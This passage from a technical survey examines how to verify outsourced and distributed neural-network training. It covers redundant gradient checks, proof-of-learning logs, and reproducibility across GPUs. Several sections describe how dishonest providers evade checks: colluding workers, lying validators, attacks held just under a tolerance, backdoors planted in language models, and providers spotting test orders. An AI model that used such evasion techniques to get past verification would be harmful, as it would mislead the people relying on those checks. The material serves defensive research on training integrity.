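Gupta and Vaidya measure the cost by computation efficiency, the number of gradients used for the update divided by the number that the workers compute. Ordinary training has an efficiency of 1, DRACO 1/(2f + 1), and the scheme with f + 1 copies at every step 1/(f + 1). For the randomized scheme, they show that the expected efficiency is at least

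1 − p · 2f/(2f + 1)

With f = 3 and p = 10%, this is 91%, compared with 14% for DRACO and 25% for copying at every step.

An average of this kind understates the scheme's extra work. In 100 steps without any mismatch, the workers compute each gradient once in 90 steps and four times in ten, which makes 130 computations for every 100 used. The average efficiency over these steps is 92.5%, but the cluster does 30% more arithmetic, or p · f. This extra work grows with the number of dishonest workers the operator wants to guard against. It would reach 60% if all ten checks needed seven copies, but three dishonest workers can force that in at most three steps. An operator with a trusted machine can recompute the shares there instead, an option that Gupta and Vaidya also mention. One recomputation is then enough, and the extra work falls to p.

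### Peers that check one another

All these designs need a trusted server that receives every worker's gradient. With the 256 MB gradients of the small cluster that Avesani and colleagues describe, 1,000 workers would send that server 256 GB at every step. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, do without it. Their method is meant for volunteers or small research groups that pool their machines to train a model on public data. Each participant is a peer, and fewer than half of the peers may be dishonest. A step runs as follows:

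1. A public random seed determines each peer's batch. The peer computes its gradient, cuts it into as many pieces as there are peers, and broadcasts a hash of every piece.
2. Each peer collects one piece from everybody and averages these pieces under a rule, called clipping, that limits how far a single contribution can pull the result. It broadcasts a hash of the result before sending the result back.
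3. The peers jointly draw a random number that none of them can predict or steer. They use it to test whether everyone averaged correctly, which takes only a few numbers per pair of peers.
4. The same random number selects m validators and a peer for each to check. A validator recomputes the gradient that its peer has just delivered, and in return does not compute one of its own for the next step.
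5. If a validator reports a discrepancy, all other peers recompute the disputed gradient and compare its hash with the one broadcast earlier. If the hashes differ, they ban the accused. If the hashes match, they ban the accuser.

The last step works only if honest machines reproduce a gradient bit for bit, which different hardware often fails to do.

Some offences leave nothing for others to recompute, for example when one peer refuses to send its data to another. In these cases, any peer can have another removed, but it must leave too. Each such removal takes out at least one attacker and at most one honest peer, so a dishonest minority remains a minority. However, if seven of 16 peers are attackers and each removes an honest peer, only two peers are left to finish the training.

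Gorbunov and colleagues tested this ratio, seven attackers among 16 peers, with ResNet-18 learning to classify small pictures. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step. When one of them became a validator, it never reported anything. The peers usually banned all seven within 150 steps. This fits a simple estimate. With one validator per step, an attacker has a chance of about 1/16 · 9/15, or 3.8%, of facing an honest validator at each step, and at that rate all seven would be banned within 150 steps 98% of the time. With strong clipping and one validator, the model recovered from every type of attack but one. It recovered from that one with two validators, which took an eighth of the computing power. ALBERT-large, a language model trained on 16 machines with seven attackers, also recovered. Both models were small even for 2022, though the team reports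 that the method stayed efficient with 64 machines.

Attackers are easiest to catch when they send false gradients at every step. If all seven had done so in only four steps, an honest validator would have had about a 70% chance of catching at least one of them. Most of the others would probably have stayed in the run, and the peers would already have applied the false updates. In that case the clipping rule matters more than the validators. The experiments also didn't include a backdoor. Like those of Chen and colleagues and Konstantinidis and colleagues, they measured only how well the model learned its ordinary task.

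*Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (Tupitsa, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) extends the random checks to problems in which one set of numbers minimizes a quantity while another maximizes it, such as training a network on inputs that an opponent distorts as harmfully as possible. Here a server picks the validators, and after a mismatch it removes both the validator and the peer it checked, without finding out who was right. This avoids the joint recomputation but can remove one honest worker for every dishonest one. In a test with 150 workers, 20 of them dishonest, the rule could have removed up to 20 honest workers as well. In a second test, 20 workers, four of them dishonest, trained a network to read handwritten digits. The method with random checks had the lowest error, closely followed by one that used robust averaging with momentum. The rule also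 assumes that two honest workers never disagree, because a mismatch between them would make the server remove both without removing an attacker.

### Comparing what the copies do

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) compares how the resulting models behave, so their gradients don't need to be identical. The client has little computing power but can hire several cloud providers. One provider does the whole training in short sub-runs and returns the model after each. At randomly chosen points, the client also sends the current weights and the next sub-run to the other providers.

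The client then measures the distance between each pair of returned models. Honestly trained copies differ only by chance, for example in data order or rounding, so the distances between them are small and similar. A provider that plants a backdoor trains its model on a second task as well as the agreed one, which moves the model away from the others. The client can therefore look for an outlier without knowing what the backdoor looks like. Short sub-runs help because honest copies have less time to diverge.

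In an experiment where half of the providers were malicious and each malicious one planted its own backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of them. It remained accurate with as few as three providers. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method that searches a finished model for a hidden trigger, failed when the provider lowered the learning rate on the backdoor examples.

This is the most direct evidence that duplicated training can expose a backdoor, but it applies only to the sub-runs the client duplicates. Duplicating a tenth of them on two additional providers adds 20% to the computation and still misses a backdoor planted in a single sub-run nine times out of ten.

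### Collusion between the copies

If four of 15 workers collude in the way that suits them best, what they can achieve depends on the number of copies and on how the operator distributes those copies.

| Design | Computations per gradient used | Share of gradients the colluders can corrupt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No copies | 1 | 27% |
| DRACO | 9 | None |
| f + 1 copies, more after a mismatch | 5, at most 9 in up to four steps | None |
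| DETOX | 3 | 40% |
| Aspis | 3 | 6% |
| Random checks of 10% of steps with f + 1 copies | 1.4 | 27% in unchecked steps until the server expels them, none in checked steps |

The zeros hold only if the operator has estimated f correctly. If it plans for one dishonest worker and there are two, both copies of a gradient may be false and identical. When a single provider controls all the machines, every worker may be dishonest, and no number of copies inside its cluster can prove that the provider is honest. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues therefore use several providers, which they assume do not collude or plant the same backdoor. Two providers that return similarly manipulated models would look like a group of honest ones, much as the colluders do in Aspis.

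In a large cluster with few dishonest workers, an operator can rely on far fewer than f + 1 copies if it chooses the workers at random. If ten of 10,000 workers collude and a randomly chosen second worker recomputes one colluder's false gradient, that worker is also a colluder 0.09% of the time. Even if a tenth of the cluster colludes, nine out of ten checks still catch the false gradient. In the detection formula, this lowers d, the chance that a check detects a wrong result, from 1 to 0.9.

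This changes if the colluders know their partners before they submit anything, since two colluders can compare their batches and see that they match. Suppose the operator sorts all 10,000 workers into new random pairs at every step. The ten colluders form 45 possible pairs, each with a 1 in 9,999 chance of occurring at a given step. Over 100,000 steps, two colluders would share a batch about 450 times, and if they cheated only then, the operator would never see a mismatch. Keeping the same random pairs throughout lowers the chance that any two colluders are paired to 0.45%, but it gives an attacker plenty of time to take over its partner's machine. The operator would do better to choose the second worker only after the first has submitted its gradient, as in Gupta and Vaidya's randomized scheme, or at least a hash of it, as in Gorbunov and colleagues' scheme.

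### A validator that lies

A dishonest validator can cover for a cheat by reporting a match. In the scheme of Gorbunov and colleagues, it can do this without risk because nobody checks a validator that reports no problem. This only lowers the probability of detection. With seven attackers among 16 peers, an attacker chosen for a check gets another attacker as its validator 40% of the time. The f extra copies in Gupta and Vaidya's scheme prevent this.

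Because workers can make false accusations, a scheme needs a rule for deciding who is right. Gupta and Vaidya use a majority vote, and Hofmeister and colleagues use the server's own computation. In both schemes, a worker that starts a dispute by lying exposes itself. Under the rule of Gorbunov and colleagues, a false accusation forces every peer to recompute one gradient, which is roughly the work of a full training step, but each accuser can do this only once. In the scheme of Tupitsa and colleagues, the server cannot tell a false accusation from a justified one, so a dishonest worker can always get an honest one removed by giving up its own place. This exchange could favor an attacker with a few cheap machines among many expensive ones.

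### Work that a worker can recognize as duplicated

A worker gains nothing by knowing that its work is duplicated if the operator has several workers compute every gradient at every step. Both Chen and colleagues and Konstantinidis and colleagues even assume that attackers know the whole assignment of work to workers. Only designs with occasional checks need to hide which work is checked. A validator in the scheme of Gorbunov and colleagues knows its role, but it contributes no gradient while it checks, so it can only lie about another worker's gradient.

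In outsourced training, the main provider receives the same request whether or not the client also sends a sub-run to other providers, so it can learn of the check only from one of them. The other providers can easily guess that they are part of a check, since they receive a short job that starts from half-trained weights. They may behave honestly because they suspect this, but that does no harm, because the client is testing the main provider.

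A test is harder to hide when it is the whole job. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), a consumer protection authority trains a pool of clean and deliberately poisoned models on a task of its choice. It then orders the same training from a provider and uses the pool to classify the model it gets back. A provider that recognizes the order as a test, perhaps from a standard dataset or an unfamiliar customer, can train that model honestly and keep poisoning others.

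## Comparing results when honest machines disagree

The schemes of Gorbunov and colleagues and of Tupitsa and colleagues treat every mismatch as proof of an error, which is justified only if honest workers always return the same numbers. But two honest GPUs with the same weights and batch often return slightly different gradients. A verifier can eliminate these differences, so that every mismatch is an error, or accept results that are close enough, which also lets small manipulations through.

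### Rounding and the order of additions

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of almost every operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in FP16, a format with 16 bits per number:

- (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

Neither calculation contains a mistake. In the second line, the exact value of the bracket is −65,503, which the computer rounds back to −65,504 because FP16 numbers of that size are 32 apart.

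A gradient entry is the sum of very many products. A GPU splits this sum among many threads and then combines their partial sums. In many kernels (the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU), each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can change even between two runs on the same GPU. *DASH* (2026) measured the effect on attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. Over ten identical computations of the gradient, the largest deviation in any entry averaged 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ with an ordinary kernel and was exactly zero with one that fixes the order.

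*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains that the order of additions also depends on the batch size, because kernels combine partial sums differently when they process more rows at once. A verifier that recomputes a worker's share in four passes instead of two may therefore get different bits on the same chip.

Different chips add numbers in different ways. Badash and colleagues ran targeted tests on NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, the units that multiply small blocks of matrices, and found that Ampere chips add the first eight of 16 products to the running total and then the other eight. The newer Hopper chips add all 16 at once. Suppose the first two products are 1,000,000 and −1,000,000, the last is 0.001 and the rest are zero. By this account, an Ampere chip cancels the two large products first and returns 0.001. A Hopper chip aligns all the products to the scale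 of the largest, where 0.001 is too small to register, and returns 0.

Even random numbers generated from the same seed can differ between GPUs. Srivastava and colleagues found that five types of GPU produced identical numbers only for requests of up to 40,960 numbers. As requests grew larger, one type after another deviated. The researchers solved this by drawing the numbers in smaller blocks.

Most machine-learning frameworks offer a deterministic mode, which makes a program return the same bits every time on the same GPU. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a project to make a whole training run auditable, distinguishes this from bitwise reproducibility across different hardware. The same run can still produce different bits on another model of GPU.

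### How small differences grow

A rounding difference in one step changes the weights slightly, so the next step computes its gradient at a slightly different point. For a single weight under the simple update rule, the difference δ between two runs develops approximately as

δ(t) = (1 − η · h) · δ(t−1) + r(t)

Here η is the learning rate, h is the rate at which the gradient changes with the weight, and r is the new rounding difference added in the step. Old differences shrink if h is positive and not too large, and grow if h is negative. With η · h = −0.001, a difference grows 2.7-fold in 1,000 steps and about 22,000-fold in 10,000. A real network has millions of weights that affect one another, and h changes as training proceeds, so some differences fade while others grow.

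Srivastava and colleagues observed that models trained on different GPUs moved further apart during training, but the final distance was small compared with the effect of changing the data order. Across ten pairs of models, the average L2 distance between weights (the square root of the sum of all squared differences) was 1.1 when only the GPU differed and 133 when the order of the data differed. Replay limits the growth because it begins at a checkpoint, so the differences have only one stride in which to build up.

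### Identical chips in one cluster

An operator that checks its own workers usually has many identical GPUs, so it needs only kernels that add in a fixed order for the results to match. Developers have recently made these kernels much faster. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes deterministic kernels for all of training. These kernels also give each token the same result regardless of its position in a batch. DeepSeek wanted this mainly for debugging and for consistency between training and use, and calls the loss of speed minimal.

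*FoldAttention* (2026) reports that the deterministic modes of FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4, two widely used attention kernels, take 24% and 19% longer, respectively, than the ordinary modes to compute gradients. Attention is only part of a training step, so the whole step slows down less. With *FoldAttention*'s own deterministic kernel, the training step of a language model with a billion weights took within 0.5% of the time it took with nondeterministic kernels. When rerun, the ordinary kernels reproduced their results bit for bit on at most 8% of the input shapes tested.

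A sum that comes out the same in any order can avoid the overhead of a fixed order. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes the classic form of this idea, a 2,098-bit accumulator that can hold any sum of 64-bit numbers exactly, so the computer rounds only once, at the end. *FoldAttention* also uses a sum that does not depend on the order, which lets each of the GPU's processors take more work when it becomes free.

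With such kernels, an operator can compare hashes of two gradients and treat any difference as an error. This works only if the second worker uses the same software and divides its share into the same passes. Replaying complete steps is harder for a verifier with fewer machines than the original run, because the verifier must also add the gradients of all K workers in the original order.

### Logging the rounding decisions

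Clients and outside verifiers often have different GPUs from the provider. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, the prover and the verifier both compute with 64-bit numbers and round the output of every layer to 32 bits. Their results normally differ only in the last digits, so rounding removes the difference. However, two results on opposite sides of a rounding boundary still round to different numbers.

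If the prover computes 2.4999 and the verifier computes 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. To prevent this mismatch, the prover logs that it rounded down, and the verifier does the same and also gets 2. But if the prover computes 2.0001 and the verifier 1.9999, both round to 2 without the log, and a verifier that followed a "down" entry would get 1. The prover should therefore log a direction only for values near a rounding boundary such as 2.5.

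Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2, a 117-million-weight language model, on Shakespeare. They used three NVIDIA GPUs (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti), and every pairing of prover and verifier ended with identical weights. Rounding without the log did not achieve this. Each step took the prover 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as a step without rounding or disk writes, and the verifier 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Developers who now train in 16-bit formats or lower would probably lose much more speed by switching to 64 bits.

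For GPT-2, the log took up 20 MB per step of 512 tokens. Its size grows with the number of layer outputs, and therefore with the number of tokens. At the same rate, the similarly sized model that Avesani and colleagues describe would need about 20 GB per step, because each step has 524,288 tokens. Nearly all of the log is unnecessary, since the verifier used only about 21 entries per step for GPT-2. When Srivastava and colleagues rounded more coarsely, to 27 bits instead of 32, the verifier did not need the log. Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees that differences will stay within the extra digits.

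The log also lets a dishonest prover choose how borderline values are rounded. With 21 such values in a step, there are 2²¹, or about two million, possible combinations. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the prover cannot plant a particular backdoor this way, because every combination still comes from the declared data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to later work. In their published procedure, the verifier also follows a logged direction without checking whether its own value is near a boundary. A dishonest prover could therefore shift many other values by one unit in the last place, as in the example with 1.9999. The verifier could prevent this by ignoring log entries for values that are not close to a boundary.

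### Fixing the order on every chip

Arun and colleagues built RepOps, a library of reproducible operators, so that the two parties in a Verde dispute can compare hashes. It needs no rounding log because it makes every GPU add in the same order. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum:

C(i, j) = A(i, 1) · B(1, j) + A(i, 2) · B(2, j) + …

RepOps computes different entries in parallel but adds the terms of each entry one after another. A 4,096 × 4,096 result has almost 17 million entries, which provides plenty of parallel work. A 256 × 256 result has only 65,536, and RepOps takes about three times as long as the standard library to compute it. For large matrices, RepOps takes about 35% longer than the standard library on a T4 GPU and 60% to 70% longer on an RTX 3090. With RepOps, training a Llama model with a billion weights took 67% longer on an A100 and 374%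 longer on the smaller T4, and fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights took 126% longer.

These comparisons are with ordinary training in FP32. RepOps supports only FP32 because GPUs follow the common arithmetic standard less consistently in shorter formats. RepOps also ensures identical results only when each party uses a single GPU. Arun and colleagues leave averaging gradients across several GPUs to future work.

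*CertiSum* (2026) lifts both restrictions for one number format. It trains in MXFP4, a four-bit format, and merges partial results exactly. The training state stays bit-for-bit identical on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, even when the operator divides the work among a different number of GPUs. The method is often faster than ordinary training in BF16, a 16-bit format, but that comparison doesn't show how much exact merging slows four-bit training. Clients who want to train at higher precision can't use it. Still, it weakens the older view that bit-exact results on different makes of chip are necessarily slow.

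### Imitating the original chip

With Hawkeye, the provider can keep its kernels unchanged. Badash and colleagues used tests to work out how Tensor Cores order, align and round additions, then wrote a program that reproduces this on a CPU. The program matched the GPU exactly in all 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 blocks. It covers three generations of NVIDIA chips and 8-bit and 16-bit formats, which RepOps cannot handle. The verifier must know which GPU the provider used.

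The imitation is slow. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took between 41 and 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, one worker-step in the small cluster of Avesani and colleagues requires about as much arithmetic as 370 such multiplications, which would take about five hours. This speed is acceptable for settling a dispute over a single operation, but hardly for routine checks of a large run.

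Hawkeye also reproduces only matrix multiplication. Badash and colleagues have not yet built it into a complete model, and attention and convolution (the main operation in many image classifiers) need further reverse engineering. If the provider's kernel adds partial sums in the order threads finish, the verifier cannot reproduce that order from knowledge of the chip alone, so the provider would still have to use deterministic software.

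### What a tolerance lets through

A verifier that cannot reproduce a result bit for bit needs a tolerance. The original proof-of-learning scheme, for example, accepts a logged checkpoint if its distance from the recomputed weights is below a threshold. A dishonest provider can therefore alter the weights and still pass, as long as the difference stays below that threshold.

A dishonest provider can exploit the tolerance in every interval, because each replay starts from the logged checkpoint, which already includes any earlier manipulation. Suppose the tolerance lets the weights move by ε per interval. If rounding errors of that size point in random directions, they add up to about 32ε over 1,000 intervals. A provider that always pushes the weights in the same direction can move them by 1,000ε and still pass every check.

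A single distance also lets the provider concentrate its manipulation. If a million weights each have an honest error of 10⁻⁶, the L2 distance is 10⁻³. A provider that computes everything else exactly can put the whole 10⁻³ into one weight, a thousand times that weight's honest error.

### A boundary measured on ten types of GPU

Su and colleagues designed the test in OVIG to leave a dishonest provider less room to cheat. The verifier replays a training interval, then computes the gradient on the same batch at its own final weights and at the provider's. It compares these gradients instead of the weights because two weight changes of equal size can affect the loss very differently, and the gradient reflects this better than the distance between the weights does.

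They set the limits as follows:

1. The client or a calibration service trains honestly for a small number of intervals, for example five.
2. Each type of GPU replays these intervals. For every gradient entry, the calibrator records the largest difference on any GPU, both in absolute terms and relative to the size of the entry.
3. It sorts the differences and reads off 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th.
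4. It multiplies each percentile by a safety factor of 3.

The result is two profiles, one absolute and one relative. An interval passes only if its differences stay below both profiles at every percentile. A provider that concentrates its manipulation in a few entries exceeds the limits at the highest percentiles, even if the total manipulation is small.

Nine of the ten GPU types were from NVIDIA, ranging from the small L4 to the A100 and the RTX 5090, and the tenth was AMD's MI300X. Calibrating for longer changed the limits by at most 7.3% at the percentiles that Su and colleagues report. Differences between honest machines were largest early in training, so limits set from the first steps tend to be looser than necessary later on.

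The highest false rejection rate mentioned earlier, 0.433%, comes from limits without the safety factor. With the factor, reused limits had an average rate of 0.055%, or 17 rejected intervals. Eleven of these occurred when Su and colleagues applied limits from a dataset of mathematics problems to general instructions. The reverse transfer caused none, and neither did switching between three NVIDIA GPUs. A verifier should therefore probably recalibrate when the data change, even if the hardware stays the same.

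To save time, the verifier can compare a random sample of gradient entries. For a layer with 24.9 million entries, a sample of 200,000 cut the time for computing the percentiles from 7.3 seconds to 0.04 seconds. The sample gives almost the same profile, but it would include a single conspicuous entry only 0.8% of the time. Sampling is less likely to miss a change in one weight, because such a change usually affects many gradient entries.

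### Shortcuts and an attack within the limits

The lazy provider's shortcuts described earlier produced differences far above the limits, even when Su and colleagues dropped only one of ten parts of a batch. Slight changes to the input data did too. In each test they tampered with 200 of 1,000 intervals, and the check rejected exactly those 200. At a stride of 1, the differences averaged between about 700 and 2.4 million times the limit.

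Their adaptive attack is a better test of the tolerance. The provider knows the limits and adds a second gradient that pushes the model towards a chosen wrong answer:

G(attack) = G(normal) + λ · G(target)

It then searches for the largest λ between 0 and 1 that still passes. For each model, Su and colleagues chose the 100 examples it got right by the smallest margin and tried to switch the model's output to its second choice. After 100 manipulated steps with no check, the attack succeeded on 86% of the examples for Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, and on all of them for the image classifier ResNet-152 and the language model BERT-large.

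For comparison, they repeated the attack using the L2 distance between the final weights as the test. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when it had to pass each test.

| Test and model | Stride 1 | Stride 10 | Stride 100 | Stride 400 | Stride 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2 distance, Qwen3-4B | 0% | 5% | 13% | 31% | 100% |
| L2 distance, BERT-large | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% | 11% |
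| L2 distance, ResNet-152 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OVIG, all three models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Results from honest machines differ more over a longer interval, so a distance threshold has to be larger, which also lets an attacker deviate further without being detected. A shorter interval does not always help, as the ResNet-152 result shows.

For Qwen3-4B at a stride of 1, OVIG's limits allowed a λ of about one millionth. After 100 steps, the attack had closed only about 1/71,000 of the median gap between the right answer and the target. If the effect continued to accumulate at the same rate, the provider would need about 7 million steps to change the median example. Su and colleagues did not test such long attacks, but the margin is large, especially because they picked the examples that were easiest to change.

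The attack was also limited because it only scaled one given direction until it hit the limit at one percentile. A provider that adjusted its manipulation entry by entry could use the room left at the other percentiles. The experiments also tried to change individual answers, not to plant a backdoor that works on many inputs.

Su and colleagues configured the competing tests themselves, without fully reproducing the original systems. They set the L2 threshold at the largest distance between results from honest machines, with no safety factor, so it does not seem unusually loose. The test's designers might still have calibrated it differently.

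The zeros are also hard to extend to training a whole large model. In the main Qwen3-4B experiments, Su and colleagues trained about 25 million weights, or 0.6% of the model. They measured honest differences with a billion trainable weights but did not report the attack at that size. In their test of undeclared low precision, the declared format was FP32. A run that used BF16 would have much larger honest differences and need looser limits, because BF16 keeps 16 fewer binary digits of each number.

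OVIG leaves attacks on the optimizer state out of scope. This is a gap, because the two gradients the verifier compares depend on the weights and the batch but not on Adam's running averages. A provider could store altered averages in a checkpoint, and the replay of the next interval would start from them and reproduce their effect. OVIG does check the optimizer state for consistency, but its experiments do not show how much manipulation that check would miss.

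Finally, the limits restrict the provider only in intervals that the verifier opens. In all the others, it can use any λ it likes.

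## Proof-of-learning: a training log that can be replayed

To open an interval, the verifier needs a log of everything the replay depends on, and a rule for choosing which intervals to open. Jia and colleagues proposed both in 2021. Their proof-of-learning is a training log meant to show that the prover did the computation it claims and did it correctly. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) writes the condition for a valid log in one line:

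d( W(i+1), g(W(i), x(i)) ) ≤ δ for every i

Here W(i) is the i-th stored set of weights, x(i) is the data the prover used next, g is the training procedure, d is a distance measure and δ is the tolerance. Jia and colleagues also want checking to use no more resources than training, and forging to use at least as many as training.

Blockchain researchers also use the name "proof-of-learning" for schemes in which computers secure a blockchain by solving machine-learning problems instead of useless puzzles, as in *SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025).

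### The four parts of the log

- **Weights.** The prover stores a copy at the end of every interval, so that each replay has a starting point and a result to compare with.
- **Data indices.** These list which examples were in each batch, for every step, so that the verifier can rebuild the batches between two checkpoints.
- **Data signatures.** The prover hashes the examples in each batch. Otherwise a forger could make up the weights first and look for data that seem to connect them later.
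- **Other settings.** These include the architecture, loss function, optimizer and learning rates.

In Jia and colleagues' published code, each checkpoint also contains the optimizer state. For their test models, this is momentum, a running average of past gradients. The code hashes the whole dataset once instead of hashing each batch, so the verifier needs the whole dataset to check the hash.

The weights take up most of the space in the log. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, has about 270,000 weights, or roughly 1 MB at four bytes each. Jia and colleagues trained it for 200 epochs (passes through the dataset) of 390 steps each. Storing the weights once per epoch takes about 200 MB, and storing them at every step takes about 84 GB. Saving them as 16-bit numbers halves both figures.

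### Creating and checking a proof

The prover creates the proof as follows:

1. It draws random starting weights by a standard method, or takes an existing model that has its own proof.
2. At the start of each epoch, it assigns the examples to batches at random.
3. At every step, it updates the weights and records the batch's indices, its hash and the settings. At the end of every interval, it also stores the weights.
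4. It encrypts the log with the verifier's public key, so that nobody else can copy it, and signs the result.
5. It publishes the proof, or just its signature, with a timestamp, so that a thief cannot claim to have been first.

The prover can keep the dataset private until somebody challenges the proof, because the hashes already fix its content. The verifier then proceeds as follows:

1. It checks the signature and decrypts the log.
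2. It checks where the starting weights came from.
3. For each epoch, it measures how far the weights moved in every interval and selects the Q intervals with the largest movement.
4. It checks the data for these intervals against the hashes, loads the stored weights and repeats the steps.
5. It rejects the whole proof if any result differs from the next stored checkpoint by more than the tolerance.

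Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) clarify in *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* that the verifier, not the prover, should choose the stride, because a longer stride requires a larger tolerance.

### Where the chain starts

Standard methods draw each layer's starting weights from a known distribution, such as a normal distribution whose width depends on the layer's size. The verifier uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to measure how far each layer's starting weights depart from the claimed distribution, and rejects the proof if any layer departs too far.

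The test detects even brief training. At a significance level of 1%, ResNet-20 failed it after seven steps on average and the larger ResNet-50 after one, when both models were still hardly better than guessing. The test can also reject honest provers. If each of 20 layers has a 1% chance of failing, honestly drawn random weights fail about 18% of the time. The prover can avoid this by running the test before training and drawing new weights if they fail, or the verifier can use a stricter significance level.

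If training began from an existing model, that model's own proof may depend on an earlier one. The verifier keeps a record of the proofs it has accepted so it doesn't have to check them again. The chance that an honest chain passes is the product of the chances for each proof, so ten proofs that each pass 99% of the time all pass only about 90% of the time. Jia and colleagues consider very long chains a limitation of the scheme. A more immediate difficulty is that every earlier developer must have kept a log. A company can't complete the chain if it fine-tunes an openly published model that has no log.

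### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance has to lie between two distances that the verifier can measure in advance:

largest honest difference < δ < reference distance

The reference distance is the distance between two models that different parties trained independently, with the same architecture and data but different starting weights and batch orders. Jia and colleagues measured this distance and the distance between an honest run and its replay for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). The table gives the largest L2 distance between an honest run and its replay as a share of the reference distance.

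| Replay | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One step at a time, from stored weights | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| All 78,000 steps in one go | 95.5% | 81.5% |
| All 78,000 steps, deterministic mode | 56.9% | 81.6% |

A replay of the whole run ends nearly as far from the original as an unrelated model would, even with the same starting weights and batches. When each replay covered only one epoch, the difference stayed well below the reference distance. Many developers already save a checkpoint every epoch, so the log needs no extra storage for weights. Deterministic mode helped only ResNet-20, and it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

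The two limits are far apart, and advice on where to set the tolerance between them varies. The original paper suggests the average size of a few training updates, or a range prescribed by law. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) recommends about a hundredth of the reference distance. The default L2 limit in the published code is 10, or 14% of the reference distance for ResNet-20. The code also limits three other distance measures, and those limits are tighter for ResNet-20.

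A verifier has good reason to be lenient, because it rejects the whole proof if a single replay fails. With two replays in each of 200 epochs, an honest prover has to pass 400 times. If 0.1% of honest replays failed, the verifier would reject 33% of honest proofs.

### Why replay the largest updates?

Jia and colleagues give two reasons for replaying the largest updates instead of a random sample. Genuine updates tend to be small, since large ones overshoot. A forger's shortcuts, such as training briefly at a high learning rate or joining unrelated weights, tend to produce large updates.

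In the test of the second case, the thief trained a new model from a random start for a few steps, fine-tuned the stolen model for one epoch, and joined the two logs. Every step in the combined log was genuine except the jump from the new model to the stolen one. Random checks are weakest when only one unit is wrong, as it is here. A verifier that replays 200 of the 78,000 steps at random finds the jump only 0.26% of the time. The jump was about as large as the reference distance and much larger than any genuine update, so replaying the largest update of each epoch would always find it. The experiment used a stride of 1. The weights move further over 100 steps, and it is unclear how much of this margin would remain at that stride.

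The share of the training that the verifier repeats is

Q × stride / steps per epoch

With Q = 1 and a stride of 1, the verifier recomputes about 0.3% of the training steps. With the default values in the code, Q = 2 and a stride of 100, it recomputes 51%. If the prover saves weights only once per epoch to reduce storage, each epoch has just one interval and the verifier has to repeat the whole run. The scheme can therefore save storage or verification compute, but not both. The rule of checking Q intervals per epoch also needs adapting for language models, which are often trained on most of their text only once, so two intervals per epoch could mean two in the entire run.

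More seriously, the prover can influence which intervals the verifier opens. Jia and colleagues point out that a forger who knows Q can make Q genuine updates per epoch with a huge learning rate, and the verifier will replay only those. They suggest increasing Q, adding some random checks, or periodically testing the model's performance, which such updates would probably damage.

The largest-update rule also works poorly against lazy provers. Nguyen and colleagues simulated a forger that skips part of the training and logs the same weights at the start and end of each skipped stretch. The updates for these stretches are zero, so the rule would never select them as long as each epoch contained at least Q genuine intervals. Nguyen and colleagues choose which intervals to check at random instead.

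### Why a forger should gain nothing

The security argument concerns a thief who has the finished weights, architecture, settings and whole dataset, but does not know the starting weights, batch order or rounding noise of the original run. Jia and colleagues distinguish four types of spoof.

| Type | What the thief produces | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining-based | An exact copy of the owner's log | The run could have taken too many paths |
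| Stochastic | A different valid log that ends at the same weights | Working backwards costs as much as training |
| Structurally correct | An invalid log that passes anyway | Breaks appear among the largest updates |
| Distillation-based | A valid log for a modified model that performs as well | The start is not random and has no proof |

In proof-of-learning, a spoof counts as dishonest only if it takes less computation than training. A thief who repeats all of the training also gets a valid proof, but has saved no computation by stealing the model.

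Jia and colleagues proved that the entropy of a training run, roughly the number of bits needed to specify which path it took, grows in proportion to the number of steps. If each step added one bit, a run of 78,000 steps could take 2^78,000 paths, too many for the thief to guess the right one. Jia and colleagues welcome less noise because it makes checking easier, but their proof assumes that hardware and software add independent noise at every step. With the deterministic kernels now available for identical chips, this noise is zero, and the thief lacks only the starting weights and the batch order.

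The thief does not need the original path, however, and could try to construct another one by working backwards from the stolen weights. For one step, this means finding weights W(t−1) that satisfy

W(t−1) − η · g(W(t−1)) = W(t)

The gradient g depends on the weights that the thief is looking for, so there is no known formula for the solution. The thief has to try candidates, and each attempt requires computing at least one gradient, which is about as much work as a training step. Jia and colleagues therefore argue that working backwards takes at least as much computation as training, but they state this as a conjecture because they don't know how to prove it.

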